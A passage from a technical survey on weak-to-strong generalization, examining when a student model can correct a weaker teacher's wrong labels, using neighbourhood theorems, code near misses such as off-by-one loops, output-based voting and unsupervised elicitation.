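| Student trained to imitate the teacher only | 38.46 |
| Student trained with the new method | 40.13 |

The student that only imitated the teacher scored about the same as the teacher, and the new method added less than two points. The gains were much larger in mathematics, where the average rose to 51.91 with a teacher that scored 38.66. On one set of logic puzzles, a student reached about 88% with help from a teacher that solved only 29%.

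These results show that a weak teacher doesn't have to limit its student when a reliable check is available. The reward comes from the tests, so the results aren't evidence of pseudolabel correction. A program with an off-by-one error that passes the tests receives the same reward as a correct one. The scores also don't distinguish near misses from other failures.

### Gains that don't need neighbours

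Burns and colleagues argue that the student improves because it has already learned much of what the task requires. Some of their results support this. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, a training method that strengthened the student's confidence in its own predictions, even when these contradicted the teacher, raised typical recovery on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The method also made students copy fewer of their teachers' errors.

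A different method encouraged the student to give the same answer to a question and its paraphrase, as the theory about neighbours suggests. It produced no improvement on the language datasets tested, which suggests that inconsistency wasn't what limited these students. This doesn't refute the theory, since the students may already have been consistent, or the teacher may have made the same mistakes on paraphrases.

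Prior knowledge can also make a task look easier than it would be in practice. Burns and colleagues note that their models' pretraining data probably included many similar questions with human answers. To check whether the gains depended on this, they used AlexNet, an early image classifier, to teach classifiers built on DINO models, which had been trained on unlabelled images. AlexNet was 56.6% accurate, and its best student reached 64.2%, recovering about 42% of the gap. The student therefore didn't need earlier exposure to the answers to outperform its teacher, though it did need useful representations of the images.

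Wen and colleagues' experiments provide more evidence that the student's own knowledge matters. One of the agents' methods searched, without labels, for a direction in the student's hidden states that might separate better answers from worse ones. It used the teacher's labels to decide which end of the direction meant "better", then trained the student mainly on examples where the direction and the teacher's labels agreed. This method recovered 93% of the gap on the chat data. A second method, which relied heavily on the student's untrained judgements, worked in mathematics but failed on code, where those judgements were much weaker.

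But a method based on neighbours also did well on the chat data, recovering 75%. Among other criteria, it kept examples whose teacher labels were easy to predict from the student's representations and matched the labels of nearby examples. If the teacher overlooks details, this filter could keep wrong labels, because a near miss that the teacher accepted would appear reliably labelled when it was surrounded by correct answers that the teacher also accepted. These figures may be somewhat too high, because the agents could check their progress on the test data as often as they liked.

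*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) trains the student on both its own answers and the teacher's labels. The student first predicts whether it can answer a question correctly. If it predicts that it can, it learns from its own answer. Otherwise, it learns from the teacher's label, averaged with the labels of related questions. For near misses, the student's own answers are the more promising source, provided it can predict when it has the deciding detail right.

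A student may also improve because it and its teacher have learned different things. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) examines how a student with 60% accuracy could reach 75% by learning from a teacher with 70%. It tests whether gains depend on how similar the two models' mistakes are, using 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. Li and Cai cite it as evidence that complementary knowledge matters in addition to accuracy. A student that handles loops correctly could therefore learn the general task from a teacher that doesn't, without copying all of the teacher's off-by-one errors.

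*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a teacher that relies on a misleading cue. In its mathematical model, the student gains more when its representations are less like the teacher's. It gains most when examples that contradict the cue are about as common in the data the teacher labels as in the data the teacher learned from. If the cue is plausibility, near misses are the examples that contradict it, so a teacher trained on few near misses would be a poor choice for labelling a collection with many of them.

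Some gains require no prior knowledge. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) studies simple networks whose first layer is random and never trained, so the student is stronger only because it is larger. For certain smooth target functions, the student's error is proportional to the square of the teacher's, so if the teacher's error falls tenfold, the student's falls a hundredfold. In other cases the improvement is smaller or absent. This result gives no reason to think a student could recover a detail that had no effect on its teacher's labels.

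The two explanations predict different things about near misses. If correction depends on neighbours, a student should rarely fix an off-by-one error that its teacher overlooks in every version of a program. If correction depends on prior knowledge, the student may still fix the error, provided the student can follow the loop and training doesn't teach it to ignore what it finds. The lower recovery on code fits both explanations, because code has many near misses and the student also knew less about code. Neither explanation predicts that a student will correct a wrong birthday if it never encountered the right one.

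## Neighbourhoods defined by meaning, execution or inference

A teacher that misses an off-by-one error in every reworded copy of a function may still detect the same error in a program that looks different. Lang and colleagues' theorems allow such a program to count as a neighbour, because their only formal condition is symmetry, meaning that if one example is a neighbour of another, the reverse must also hold.

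To explain correction, a neighbourhood must still preserve labels and connect mislabelled examples to correctly labelled ones, and the student must be robust on it. Lang and colleagues' theorem can apply even if nobody can construct the neighbourhood, but checking the theorem's conditions or training a student to be consistent across the neighbourhood requires constructing at least part of it.

### Neighbours chosen with the true labels

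The simplest way to prevent label flips is to define two answers as neighbours exactly when both are correct or both are incorrect. Separation then holds by definition. Expansion also reaches its maximum, c = 1, because every correctly labelled answer is a neighbour of all the mislabelled ones in its class.

The student's robustness then becomes almost the same thing as its accuracy. If the student is right about 95% of a class, a correctly labelled answer has a 5% chance of being labelled differently from a random neighbour, and a wrongly labelled answer has a 95% chance. With η = 0.1, the student is non-robust at exactly the 5% of answers it gets wrong. Measuring its robustness would therefore mean measuring the error that the theorem was supposed to limit.

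A student that treats plausible answers as correct fails the condition altogether. If 18% of the incorrect answers are near misses and the student accepts them all, every incorrect answer has at least an 18% chance of being labelled differently from a random neighbour. The theorem doesn't apply to this student, and it gives no reason to expect training to produce a better one.

Lang and colleagues used the true labels more sparingly, to remove paraphrases that seemed to have changed the verdict. Applied to `sum_first`, this filter would keep the copies with renamed variables and remove the one with `range(n-1)`. A student could then be robust and still distinguish the near miss from correct code. But this doesn't explain why the student would respond to `n-1` and ignore a new variable name when its teacher responds to neither.

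### Rewrites that keep the behaviour

Some changes to a program cannot affect its outputs. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* lists several, including renaming a local variable, swapping two independent statements and inserting a statement that has no effect. A simple tool can make these changes without knowing whether the program is correct, and the program keeps its correct or incorrect label.

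Such a neighbourhood includes correct labels only if the teacher labels some of the rewrites differently. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) found that language models often do this. For each of five programming languages, they took 200 problems, each with one correct and one incorrect program. They changed the comments or variable names, or added unused functions, and asked models to judge the programs again. The table shows how often GPT-4o judged the Python programs correctly.

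| Change to the program | Correct programs accepted | Incorrect programs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 63.1% |
| Comment reading "correct code" | 92.2% | 51.0% |
| Variable names replaced with random letters | 87.3% | 55.4% |
| Comments that misdescribe the task | 60.5% | 82.5% |

Misleading comments led GPT-4o to reject at least half of the incorrect programs it had accepted, so many of its mistakes have correctly labelled neighbours. But the same comments made it reject many more of the correct programs. Whether a student would benefit depends on the combined verdicts on each program's versions, and the averages don't show how many incorrect programs GPT-4o rejected in most versions. GPT-4o is also an old model, so a current teacher would probably have different rates.

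The student has to be robust to these changes too, and *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) reports that renaming still alters models' conclusions about code. One solution is to hide the names from the student. Lang and colleagues show that their theorem includes an older result, by Blum and Mitchell, about examples with two parts, or views. The teacher uses only one view and the student only the other. Neighbours are examples with the same student view, so the student can't tell them apart and is robust by construction. If the two views are also independent of each other within each class, then c = 1 and

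student error ≤ (D − α) / (1 − 2α)

where D is again the student's disagreement with the teacher and α is the teacher's error. A student whose disagreement is no greater than α therefore makes no mistakes. For code, the teacher might judge a program by its names and comments, while the student sees a copy without them. But a teacher that also reads the loop, and misses the `n-1` in it, makes a mistake that depends on the student's view. The views are then no longer independent, and the result doesn't apply.

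Another solution is to train the student for consistency. *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations* found that models were best at recognising equivalent programs when half of their training programs were altered. This held for both altered and unaltered test programs.

*SemRep* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) first trained a model to write new programs that behaved like a given one, and then to edit programs on request. On EditBench, a test based on edits to real software, QwQ-32B trained this way completed 57.4% of the edits, compared with 53.7% when the whole training budget went to editing and 50.9% with no extra training. *SemRep* also reports a 6.7% improvement in robustness to changes that preserve behaviour. These results suggest that practice with equivalent programs is useful, but the training signal came from tests, so the model had no teacher's mistakes to correct.

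### Measuring expansion with a neighbourhood oracle

Lang and colleagues also worked out how to estimate expansion from a limited sample. This was difficult because two reviews in a sample are almost never paraphrases of each other, so the sample can seem to have no neighbours. There are also too many groups of reviews to check every one.

The missing neighbours come from a neighbourhood oracle, a procedure that takes an example and produces a neighbour of a required kind. In one case, the teacher had mislabelled a negative review because it contained "incredible". The oracle first paraphrased the review without that word. GPT-4 then reworded a sentence to include "horrible", which made the teacher label the new version correctly.

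The number of groups is manageable because the theorem concerns only groups that some possible student would produce. The researchers train a student and find the set U of correctly pseudolabelled reviews on which it is right and robust. They then calculate

estimated expansion = share of mislabelled reviews whose oracle neighbour is in U / share of correctly pseudolabelled reviews in U

If U contains 95% of the correctly pseudolabelled reviews and the oracle's neighbours for 80% of the mislabelled ones, the estimate is about 0.84. Lang and colleagues calculated this estimate for five students, each trained on a different random 80% of the data, and kept the lowest value.

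The estimate can be too low, because a review may have suitable neighbours that the oracle didn't produce. It can also be too high, because five students may not include the one with the worst expansion. Lang and colleagues prove that, for a large enough sample, the true value is unlikely to be much lower than the estimate for any group in the family. Finding the worst group is still computationally infeasible, so they relied on a few trained students.

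| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Measured expansion | 0.848 | 0.497 |
| Teacher's error | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Student's disagreement with the teacher | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| Bound on the student's error | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| Student's actual error | 0.04 | 0.35 |

The student's results are the worst from the five training runs, so the error on positive reviews is higher than the average given earlier. The bound correctly separated the two cases, falling below the teacher's error for negative reviews, where the student improved on its teacher, and above it for positive reviews, where the student did slightly worse.

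This result is encouraging, but it comes from only one dataset with two classes, and the calculated bounds leave out the term for examples on which the student isn't robust. By the earlier formula, the bound for negative reviews would rise above the teacher's error if the student weren't robust on more than about 26% of them.

Repeating the measurement on code would require programs with reliable true labels and a separate score for near misses. The hardest part would be the oracle. For every near miss that the teacher accepted, the oracle would have to find another incorrect program that counted as a neighbour and that the teacher rejected. In the original measurement, the teacher was a rule that counted words, so inserting "horrible" was certain to change its verdict. If the teacher were a language model, the oracle would have to generate rewrites until the model rejected one, perhaps starting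 with the changes that Moon and colleagues found effective.

Some near misses might have no such rewrite, which would lower the estimate. For a teacher with 10% error, the theorem requires an expansion above about 0.53, so the oracle would have to succeed for at least roughly half of the mislabelled programs. The researchers would also have to measure how often the student changed its label between rewrites.

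### Programs with the same outputs

Two programs can also count as neighbours if they return the same output for every input in a chosen set. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) uses this definition to group all valid programs up to a certain length. This requires running the programs, but not knowing which outputs are right.

The table below shows five versions of `sum_first`, each run on two sets of five inputs. The ordinary inputs ask for the first 3, 2 and 0 numbers of `[4, 7, 2]`, the only number of `[5]`, and all four numbers of `[3, 0, 6, 1]`. The lists in the other set all end in zero or are empty. Those inputs ask for the first 3 numbers of `[4, 7, 0]`, the first 2 of `[4, 0]`, the first 2 of `[5, 0, 0]`, the only number of `[0]`, and no numbers from `[]`.

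| Version | Outputs on ordinary inputs | Outputs on lists ending in zero | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| `range(n)` | 13, 11, 0, 5, 10 | 11, 4, 5, 0, 0 | correct |
| `sum(numbers[:n])` instead of a loop | 13, 11, 0, 5, 10 | 11, 4, 5, 0, 0 | correct |
| `range(n-1)` | 11, 4, 0, 0, 9 | 11, 4, 5, 0, 0 | incorrect |
| `range(1, n)` with `numbers[i-1]` | 11, 4, 0, 0, 9 | 11, 4, 5, 0, 0 | incorrect |
| `range(n)` with `numbers[i-1]` | 13, 6, 0, 5, 10 | 11, 4, 5, 0, 0 | incorrect |

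The ordinary inputs separate the five versions into three groups, and no group mixes correct and incorrect programs. The two versions that stop one number early are in the same group, although their loops look different, so a teacher that misses the error in one may detect it in the other. All five versions return the same outputs on the lists ending in zero, but a student that gave them all the same label would be wrong about at least two.

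With enough inputs, grouping programs by their outputs suits working programs better than broken ones, the reverse of a neighbourhood based on edits. It puts all correct programs together, provided that the request allows only one output for each input, but scatters incorrect programs among many small groups. It should therefore be good at correcting a teacher that rejects unusual but correct programs. It can correct a teacher that accepts near misses only if the teacher rejects enough other programs with the same mistake.

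Different outputs are also informative, because if two programs return 13 and 11 for the same valid input, at most one of them is correct. A teacher that accepts both `range(n)` and `range(n-1)` must therefore be wrong about at least one, even if it accepts every copy of each. Lang and colleagues' theorem does not use links between examples with opposite labels, and the outputs alone don't show which program is wrong.

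### Training on agreement between programs

The obvious way to choose is to trust the outputs that most programs produce. In *Majority Voting for Code Generation*, Launer, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, write many programs for each problem in LiveCodeBench, a collection of competition problems. They ran the programs on the collection's test inputs without using the expected outputs, and rewarded programs whose outputs matched the consensus.

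Training raised the share of correct programs from 30.8% to 36.9%. When the model trained on half the problems, its score on the other half rose from 31.6% to 34.5%, a gain smaller than the standard error. Choosing the consensus program from 64 attempts, with no training, had already given 41.2%.

The share of problems solved in at least one of 64 attempts fell from 48.9% to 45.0%. Launer and colleagues attribute the drop to training that rewarded programs that agreed on wrong outputs.

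In *Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how common such errors were. Their models generated both the programs and the test inputs. Among programs that matched the most common output on every input, 44.2% of those by Qwen3-4B and 51.9% of those by the larger Qwen3-8B failed the hidden tests. Either many programs shared a mistake or the inputs did not expose it, just as the lists ending in zero did not expose the mistake in `sum_first`.

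Disagreement was more informative than agreement. When a program matched the most common output on half of the inputs or fewer, it was wrong more than 91% of the time. Xu and colleagues therefore gave no reward for agreement and only discouraged the programs that agreed least.

| Training of Qwen3-4B | Single attempts correct | Problems with a correct program in 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0% | 34.4% |
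| Reward for agreement | 27.8% | 30.9% |
| Penalty for low agreement only | 36.7% | 46.3% |

The penalty method also raised the average on three other collections from 13.8% to 25.4%. But it doesn't penalise a near miss that many attempts share, because agreement on it is high, so the training probably helps mostly with less common mistakes.

Comparing outputs still has an advantage over comparing text. *Noisy Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Code LLMs* (2026) standardises the code, then rewards programs partly for their textual similarity to a target program. A program with `range(n-1)` would get almost the maximum similarity score when compared with one that has `range(n)`. Launer and colleagues also tested a vote based on text embeddings, and voting by outputs consistently did better.

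### The same bug in different programs

An off-by-one error is easy to overlook in `sum_first` but obvious in a program that should print the numbers from 1 to 10 and stops at 9. If the two programs are neighbours, a teacher that rejects the second provides the label needed to correct its mistaken acceptance of the first. This kind of neighbourhood can correct many more mistakes than one limited to rewordings, because the teacher's ability to detect an error can vary greatly between problems.

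The text of the code alone can't define the neighbourhood, because whether `range(n-1)` is a mistake depends on the request. The neighbours must share a relation between request and code, such as stopping one step too early, and anyone who can recognise that relation has already judged whether the program is correct. Someone could plant the same error in many working programs, but they would then know the true labels and wouldn't need a teacher.

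A student might still treat such programs alike without help. Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues' probes detected single faults in unseen programs, but mostly failed on independent attempts at the same tasks. If a student's internal representation groups errors by type in this way, the theorem could explain some corrections even though nobody constructed the neighbourhood. Correct programs share no bug, so the student would need some other neighbourhood for them.

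### Claims that entail one another

One claim entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "Ada Lovelace died in London in 1852" entails "Ada Lovelace died in London", but the reverse doesn't hold. Neighbourhoods have to be symmetric, and if one-way entailment is enough to make two claims neighbours, then neighbours can again have different labels. "Ada Lovelace died in London in 1853" is false, but it entails the true claim that she died in London. Two claims are certain to share a label only if they entail each other, which makes them rewordings of the same claim.

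One-way links can still expose mistakes. Suppose a teacher wrongly accepts "Ada Lovelace was born in 1816", and correctly accepts that she died on 27 November 1852 at the age of 36. Her date and age at death place her birth between 28 November 1815 and 27 November 1816. They would expose 1814 or 1817 as a mistake, but they are consistent with both the correct year, 1815, and the teacher's error, 1816.

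A dated event can establish Lovelace's birth year. Her mother left her father in mid-January 1816 and took Lovelace, who was about five weeks old, so Lovelace must have been born in December 1815. A student that can combine these facts has grounds for rejecting 1816, although none of the three supporting claims includes the birth year or is enough on its own.

A few lines of code can check such dates. Most other claims require a language model to judge entailment, a task where small edits also often change the answer. Lang and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover inferences from several claims at once, so evidence that such inferences help has to come from experiments.

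Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, trained models on labels that the models had generated themselves. They searched for a set of labels with a high value of

w × predictability − number of contradictions

Predictability measures how well the model can infer each label from all the others, and w is a weight. For questions about common misconceptions and school mathematics, two labels counted as contradictory if they marked different answers to the same question as correct. Without this rule, the search could make the labels easy to predict by labelling every answer as correct.

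The search starts with a few randomly labelled examples, typically eight. It then adds or revises one label at a time, and resolves each contradiction by choosing the consistent pair of labels with the highest score. Llama 3 70B on the misconceptions and Llama 3 8B on the mathematics were about as accurate when trained on the resulting labels as when trained on true labels. On the misconceptions, Llama 3 8B did moderately worse than with true labels.

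The method could reject a wrong year of death that a weak teacher had accepted, but only if the model had learned the right one. Wen, Ankner and colleagues showed a similar limit with pairs of poems: when the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than guessing. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers an explanation for both the success and the limit: such methods favour labels to which the pretrained model already assigns a high probability.

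The researchers also used the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. Its average scores matched those of an assistant trained with human labels, but it did worse on mathematics and code. Two different programs can both be correct, so the rule about different answers doesn't apply to code unless one compares the programs' outputs.

Models may also need training to apply even simple logical links. *Represented but misread* (2026) found that some models fresh from pretraining called almost every negated statement false, even though probes of their hidden states separated true ones from false ones almost perfectly. Fine-tuning on examples corrected their answers. Other models, such as Qwen3, judged negated statements perfectly from the start. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) describes a study by Ghosh and colleagues that found models were inconsistent on claims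 joined by "and", "or" or "if", and made them more consistent by fine-tuning with facts from a database.

### Answers divided into steps

A long calculation might contain the step "4 + 7 = 11", which also occurs in many other answers. Its label depends only on the step itself, so all the copies are neighbours with the same label. A teacher that misses a wrong addition in the middle of a long solution may detect it when given the step alone.

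But small error rates add up over many steps. If a teacher has an independent 5% chance of misjudging each step, it will wrongly reject at least one step in 64% of correct 20-step answers. A student that reduced the error rate to 1% per step would do so in 18%.

Checking each step individually can miss an off-by-one error. For the list 4, 7, 2 and n equal to 3, the total in `sum_first` goes from 4 to 11 to 13. With `range(n-1)`, it goes from 4 to 11 and stops. Every step that runs is correct, but the last one is missing. A complete check must therefore also test whether the loop ran as many times as the request required.

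Qin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to predict a program's output by stating the values of its variables after each block of code. The reward for the steps was

2 × weight of the blocks before the first mistake / weight of all blocks

with more weight for more complicated blocks. The model received a further reward for the right final output only if every block was right, so it gained nothing from a lucky guess. On three tests, its average accuracy was 82.57%, compared with 79.20% for the best earlier method, which rewarded only the final output.

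Qin and colleagues, however, treat an entire loop as one block and get the correct values by running the program. Their training teaches a model what a program does, but the model must still compare that with the request.

### When a test replaces the teacher's label

If a test expects 13 and a program returns 11, the program fails regardless of how the teacher labelled it. A student trained on these test results may become more accurate than its teacher, but only because it received better labels. This objection applies to Qin and colleagues' training and to *SemRep*, where running programs provided the reward.

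It doesn't apply in the same way to grouping programs by their outputs. The groups show which programs behave alike, but a teacher still has to supply the labels, and a student could use the groups to correct those labels. Launer and Xu and their colleagues didn't test this, because they used agreement among the model's own programs instead of a separate teacher.

A weak teacher can also write the tests. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used tests written by a four-billion-parameter model to guide the training of a 14-billion-parameter model, which improved about as much as it did with true labels. *ZeroCoder* (2026) describes a related method in which one model writes both programs and tests, and every program runs on every test. Working out the right answer for one input may be easier than judging a whole program, so a weak model may teach better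 by writing tests than by judging code.

The student's contribution should be measured against the accuracy of the labels that the tests produced. If a teacher is right about 70% of programs when it reads them and 85% when it writes tests, and the student reaches 88%, only the last three percentage points are pseudolabel correction. Someone who just wants working software may not care where the gain came from, but it matters for historical claims and other work that nobody can run.

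Tests also leave some mistakes for the student to correct. *Why Code, Why Now* (Zhao, 2026) classes program testing as one-sided evidence, because it can eventually expose a wrong program but never confirm a correct one. If programs are grouped by their outputs on the test inputs, a near miss that passes every test is in the same group as the programs that work, so its neighbours can't correct its label. The student would need new inputs, or a neighbour of another kind, such as a program in which the same bug is easier to see.
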